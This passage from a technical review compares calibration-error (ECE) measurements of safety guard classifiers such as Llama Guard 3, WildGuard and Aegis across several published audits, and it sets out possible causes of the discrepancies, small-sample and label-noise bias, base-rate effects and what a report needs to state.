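| Llama Guard 3 | ToxicChat | 14.5 | 7.7 | 10.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | XSTest | 13.9 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 32.3 | 26.6 | 27.2 |

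The error rates for Llama Guard 3 come from the false-alarm and miss rates in Liu and colleagues' appendix. They published no such rates for WildGuard, so its column gives the highest error rate consistent with Lek and colleagues' F1 scores.

Overconfidence alone can't make ECE higher than the error rate. Lek and colleagues' ECE is below the error rate in all eight rows, so overconfidence could explain all of it. Liu and colleagues' ECE is above it in seven rows, so their probabilities must include a good deal of underconfidence.

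Llama Guard 3's verdicts were almost certainly the same in both audits. Its F1 scores on the four sets, in table order, work out at 78.9, 54.2, 88.4 and 68.7 percent for Liu and colleagues, while Lek and colleagues report 79.1, 54.0, 88.4 and 67.8. XSTest is the clearest case, because both teams used the same 450 prompts and the F1 scores agree to the second decimal. The guard made 43 mistakes there, yet one team measured an ECE of 13.9 percent and the other 7.7. The difference must come from the probabilities or from how the teams binned them.

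*Guarding the Meaning* reports a third measurement of Llama Guard 3 8B on BeaverTails, an ECE of 25.6 percent. This is one percentage point below Lek and colleagues' figure and almost seven below Liu and colleagues', although the model's accuracy of 72.5 percent is almost the same as the 72.8 percent implied by Liu and colleagues' rates.

### Six possible causes

Nobody has rerun one audit with the other's code, so the evidence for each cause is indirect.

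| Possible cause | Status as an explanation of the gap |
|---|---|
| How the tester reads the probability | likely |
| Choice of items | shown for SafeRLHF, too small an effect elsewhere |
| Prompt template | untested; unlikely for Llama Guard 3 |
| Number of bins | untested; probably a small effect |
| Truncation of long inputs | can't explain half of the comparisons |
| Overlap with training data | can't explain any of them |

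The best candidate is how the tester reads the probability, because this can change ECE without changing any verdict. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu recorded two confidence scores for every verdict from general-purpose models, one from the logits and one that the model stated on a scale from 1 to 10. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was 19.5 percent with the logit score and 8.6 percent with the stated score.

Guards don't usually state a confidence, and there is more than one way to compute a probability from their logits. Microsoft's copy of the model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, explains only that the score is the probability of the first token, used as the unsafe probability, which leaves unclear what to do when that token is "safe". On a Hugging Face forum, ctdfuji asked for example code in *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, and a reply described a softmax over the whole vocabulary. LuisVasquezBSC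 used the same method in *Tutorial* and got an unsafe probability of 0.00004 for a harmless exchange about killing a Linux process. Liu and colleagues instead rescale over the two verdict tokens. Lek and colleagues don't say which method they used for the baselines.

These two methods give nearly the same result if the guard puts almost all of its probability on "safe" and "unsafe". The tester can introduce a larger error by reading the logits at the wrong position. The prompt format in Meta's *Llama Guard 3* requires the first line of the answer to read "safe" or "unsafe", and the prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Llama 3 models normally expect a blank line after that marker. If a tester's prompt leaves out the blank line, the guard may write it before the verdict.

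A tester who reads the first position would then compare "safe" with "unsafe" at a point where the guard is about to write neither. The mistake is easy to miss because the two-token softmax turns any two numbers into probabilities that sum to one. If the tester took the verdicts from the written text, they would still be recorded correctly, and only the ECE would be wrong. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, with ordinary F1 scores and ECEs higher than the error rate. This is a guess about their method, and checking their released code would settle it.

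The choice of items clearly matters for SafeRLHF, the fifth dataset the audits share. Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 answers at random, while Lek and colleagues drew 1,000 items only from prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe answer. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 70.6 percent and an ECE of 25.3 percent on the first selection, and an F1 of 88.6 percent and an ECE of 7.4 percent on the second. WildGuard's ECE is 23.3 percent on the first and 6.0 percent on the second.

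For BeaverTails, Liu and colleagues used only a random sample of the test set. On 2,000 items, an accuracy of 73 percent has a standard error of about one point, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce gaps of 5.7 and 10.5 points. Both teams appear to have used the full test sets for the other three datasets.

Lek and colleagues used each maker's official template, while Liu and colleagues point to their code and the model cards. Templates can matter a lot. In *Safety-Flag*, a reworded instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97 to 49 percent. Guards are sensitive to wording too. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, a guard scores the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 0.98 safe but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as only 0.41 safe. A different template seems less likely to explain the gap for Llama Guard 3, because it would have had to change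 the probabilities on four sets and leave F1 almost the same on each. It remains a possible explanation for WildGuard, since no published F1 scores allow the same check.

Liu and colleagues used 15 bins and Hu used 10, while Lek and colleagues don't say how many they used. Hu also computed ECE with bins that each hold the same number of items instead of covering the same range. This changed the ECE of the six general-purpose models by at most 0.3 points on about 1,400 items. The effect would be larger on smaller sets, but it probably wouldn't halve the ECE on XSTest.

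Liu and colleagues kept the ToxicChat and XSTest prompts at full length, and the gap on those sets is as large as elsewhere, so truncation can't explain it there. Training overlap can't explain the differences between the two audits either, since both teams tested the same released weights on the same sets. It can affect comparisons between guards, but *Safety-Flag* suggests the effect is small. The average ECE of its four guards is about 12.5 percent on all sets and 13 percent on the sets without known overlap.

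### Aegis in two studies

The reported errors for the Aegis guards differ even more. Liu and colleagues report an average ECE on prompts of 22.0 percent for the Permissive version and 22.7 percent for the Defensive one. *Safety-Flag* reports 7.6 percent for "Aegis 7B", without naming the version.

Part of the difference comes from HarmBench, where all the prompts are unsafe and the Aegis guards have ECEs of 50 to 60 percent. A fairer comparison uses the four sources that both studies share: Aegis, XSTest, WildGuardMix prompts and BeaverTails. Hu publishes only each guard's average ECE over six sets. The average over the shared four can be at most one and a half times that figure, which it would reach if the ECE on the other two sets, ToxiChat and ToxiGen, were zero.

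| Guard | Liu et al., four shared sources (%) | *Safety-Flag*, same four, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Permissive | 18.1 | 11.4 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 16.5 | 11.4 |
| WildGuard | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 25.0 | 23.3 |

Liu and colleagues' figure is higher than Hu's for every guard, even if we minimise the gap by assuming that the ECE on ToxiChat and ToxiGen is zero. It can't really be zero, so the true gap must be wider. Some of the gap could come from the class mix, because Hu balanced each set, while 65 percent of the prompts in Liu and colleagues' Aegis set are unsafe. But Liu and colleagues' figures are higher than those of three other studies, so the cause is more likely to be in how they measured calibration.

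### Small samples inflate ECE

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, the study of image classifiers mentioned earlier, found that binned ECE overestimates the true calibration error on small samples, because it counts chance differences between accuracy and confidence as miscalibration.

The effect is large for the groups of 33 to 69 answers that Liu and colleagues used to compare chatbots. Suppose a perfectly calibrated guard gives 60 verdicts, and ECE uses 15 bins, of which eight can contain verdicts. The guard gives 46 verdicts with confidence 0.97, and the other 14 fall into the seven lower bins, two in each.

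Take the bin with confidence 0.7. The guard gets both verdicts right 49 percent of the time, for a gap of 0.3. It gets one right 42 percent of the time, for a gap of 0.2, and none right 9 percent of the time, for a gap of 0.7. The average gap is

$$0.49 \times 0.3 + 0.42 \times 0.2 + 0.09 \times 0.7 = 0.294$$

This bin cannot have a gap of zero, because two verdicts can only give an accuracy of 0, 50 or 100 percent. The average gap for two verdicts with confidence $p$ is $2p^2(1-p)$. Weighted by size, the seven lower bins add 6.0 points to the ECE. The top bin holds three quarters of the verdicts but adds only 1.6 points. A guard whose true calibration error is zero therefore has an expected ECE of 7.6 percent. With 600 verdicts distributed in the same way, the expected ECE would be about 2.3 percent.

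The bias is smaller for badly calibrated guards. When the true gap in a bin is much larger than the chance variation, chance makes the measured gap too large about as often as too small, so the errors cancel out on average. Only three of Liu and colleagues' 90 combinations of guard and chatbot have an ECE below 7.6 percent, so most of the guards really are miscalibrated on these answers. Small samples mainly make well-calibrated guards look worse than they are, which makes those guards harder to tell apart.

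They also make rankings by ECE less stable than rankings by F1. Hu drew smaller samples from *Safety-Flag* 200 times and compared the resulting rankings of five general-purpose models with the full ranking. With 50 items per set, the average rank correlation was 0.99 for F1 and 0.87 for ECE. Leaving out the Aegis set didn't change the F1 ranking, but it lowered the correlation for ECE to 0.70.

Sample size can't explain why the two audits disagree on XSTest, since both used 450 prompts.

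### A score of 0.9 when unsafe messages are rare

A guard that is calibrated on a test set can be badly wrong on real traffic, because unsafe messages are usually much rarer there. The sets with only unsafe prompts were an extreme case of this problem. The size of the ordinary effect is easy to calculate with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. If $p$ is the share of unsafe items in the test set and $q$ the share in the traffic, then

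$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

Suppose a score of 0.9 is right 90 percent of the time on a test set that is half unsafe. The odds that a message with that score is unsafe are 9 to 1. If 5 percent of the traffic is unsafe, those odds are multiplied by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, which gives 9/19, or 0.47. That is a probability of 0.47/1.47, or 32 percent, so about two out of three messages with that score are harmless.

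This calculation assumes that the unsafe messages in the traffic resemble those in the test set, and that the safe ones do too. The next table shows the results, as percentages, for a guard that gives every message an unsafe probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 and is perfectly calibrated when half of the messages are unsafe.

| Unsafe share | Messages flagged | "Unsafe" verdicts that are right | "Safe" verdicts that are right | ECE |
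|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 13 (as in ToxicChat) | 20 | 57 | 98 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 99.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 99.9 | 0 |

The ECE stays at zero because every verdict has confidence 0.9 and the guard is right on 90 percent of all messages, whatever share of them is unsafe. The few overconfident "unsafe" verdicts and the many slightly underconfident "safe" ones fall into the same bin, so their errors cancel out. Binning by the unsafe probability instead of the confidence would separate the two groups and give an ECE of 16.2 percent when 5 percent of messages are unsafe.

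Real guards give a wider range of scores, so the cancellation is only partial. A low ECE on a test set or on live traffic is still not enough reason to trust the "unsafe" verdicts. An operator who knows the unsafe share of the traffic can correct the scores for it. In the example, subtracting 2.9 (the natural logarithm of 19) from the difference between the two logits turns a score of 0.9 into 0.32.

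### Wrong labels look like overconfidence

If some of a test set's labels are wrong, even a perfectly calibrated guard appears overconfident. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, and the guard gives verdicts with confidence $p$. A verdict matches its label if both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p - e(2p-1)$$

The apparent overconfidence is $e(2p-1)$. It is zero at a confidence of 0.5 and grows as confidence approaches 1, where most of the guards' verdicts fall.

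| Confidence | Apparent overconfidence, 4% of labels wrong | Apparent overconfidence, 16% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.80 | 2.4 points | 9.6 points |
| 0.98 | 3.8 points | 15.4 points |

The 16 percent figure comes from a label audit in *Safety-Flag*. Hu asked two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to label 25 items from each of six test sets without seeing the original labels. Hu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. On five of the sets, each model had a kappa of at least 0.84 with the original labels. On Aegis, kappa was only 0.68 for GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for Claude, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91.

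With 25 balanced items, these kappas imply that GPT-5.5 disagreed with about four of the original labels, Claude disagreed with about five, and the two judges disagreed with each other on about one item. Both judges must therefore have rejected the same four labels, or 16 percent. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 36 percent.

The judges may be wrong too. Two language models can share a bias, and NVIDIA's annotators used their own list of harms, which included a category for ambiguous cases. A guard that follows a different policy from the annotators looks overconfident on the items where they disagree, just as it would if the labels were wrong. A high ECE on the Aegis set, such as the 33.4 percent that Liu and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3, may therefore come partly from the labels.

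Annotator agreement on WildGuardMix gives a rough estimate of the error rate in human labels. Han, Rao and colleagues, who made the set, reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 among the three annotators of each prompt. Since 44 percent of the prompts are unsafe, this kappa means that two annotators agreed on about 78 percent of all prompts. If annotators make mistakes independently, each is wrong on about 13 percent of the prompts, and the majority vote is wrong on about 4 percent. The same calculation gives about 2 percent for responses. A perfectly calibrated guard that gave all its verdicts with confidence 0.98 would then have an ECE of about 4 percent on the prompts, a fifth of what Liu and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3.

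The real effect could be larger or smaller. Annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items, so a majority vote removes fewer errors than this calculation assumes, though Han and colleagues also rechecked the labels with GPT-4. Guards may be less confident on difficult items, where wrong labels distort ECE less. A guard trained on labels from the same annotators may learn their mistakes, which would make its ECE too low.

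Recalibrating on wrong labels also produces a temperature that is too high, because the labels make the guard look less accurate than it is and the fit lowers its confidence to match.

### Findings that agree across studies

The audits by Liu and colleagues and by Lek and colleagues report different sizes of calibration error but often agree on which guard has the lower error. Both found a lower ECE for Llama Guard 3 than for WildGuard on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, though Lek and colleagues' difference on ToxicChat is only 0.3 points. Both found a lower ECE for WildGuard on XSTest, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. *Safety-Flag* also reports a lower ECE for WildGuard, averaged over six sets.

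The order of the test sets is similar too. In both audits, WildGuard's ECE is highest on OpenAI Moderation, followed by BeaverTails, ToxicChat and XSTest. Llama Guard 3's ECE is by far the highest on BeaverTails in both. It is above 25 percent there in all three studies that report it, and both Liu and colleagues and *Safety-Flag* found that the model's missed harmful items far outnumber its false flags.

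The size of a guard's measured calibration error depends on the study's set-up. By the 10 percent rule, both guards are poorly calibrated on ToxicChat in Liu and colleagues' audit, but neither is in Lek and colleagues'. The set-up also affects rankings of guards that are only a few points apart, comparisons between prompts and responses, and nearly everything about ShieldGemma, whose results change with the policy in the prompt. Differences between guards within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons of ECE across studies.

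### What a report needs to state

An ECE is comparable with another only if readers know how both were measured. A report should give:

- the exact version of the guard, the full prompt with its policy text, and any mode or setting, such as Qwen3Guard's strict mode;
- the position and the tokens from which the probability comes, whether the softmax covers two tokens or the whole vocabulary, and how much probability the verdict tokens hold before rescaling;
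- the test split, any filtering, sampling or truncation, and the number of safe and unsafe items;
- the number and type of bins, whether they use confidence or unsafe probability, and whether an average over several sets pools the items first (for OLMo-2-7B in *Safety-Flag*, pooling gives 12.7 percent and averaging the seven sets gives 17.2);
- the error rate, computed from the same scores as the ECE, so that readers can check one against the other;
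- a confidence interval, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated guard would get on a sample of that size;
- the accuracy of "unsafe" and "safe" verdicts separately, at the unsafe share of the test set and at one closer to real traffic;
- who labelled the items, how often the annotators agreed, and whether the guard's training data overlap with the test set.

If a study published each example's label and both verdict-token logits, readers could calculate most of the numbers themselves. The data Hu released with *Safety-Flag* come close to this.
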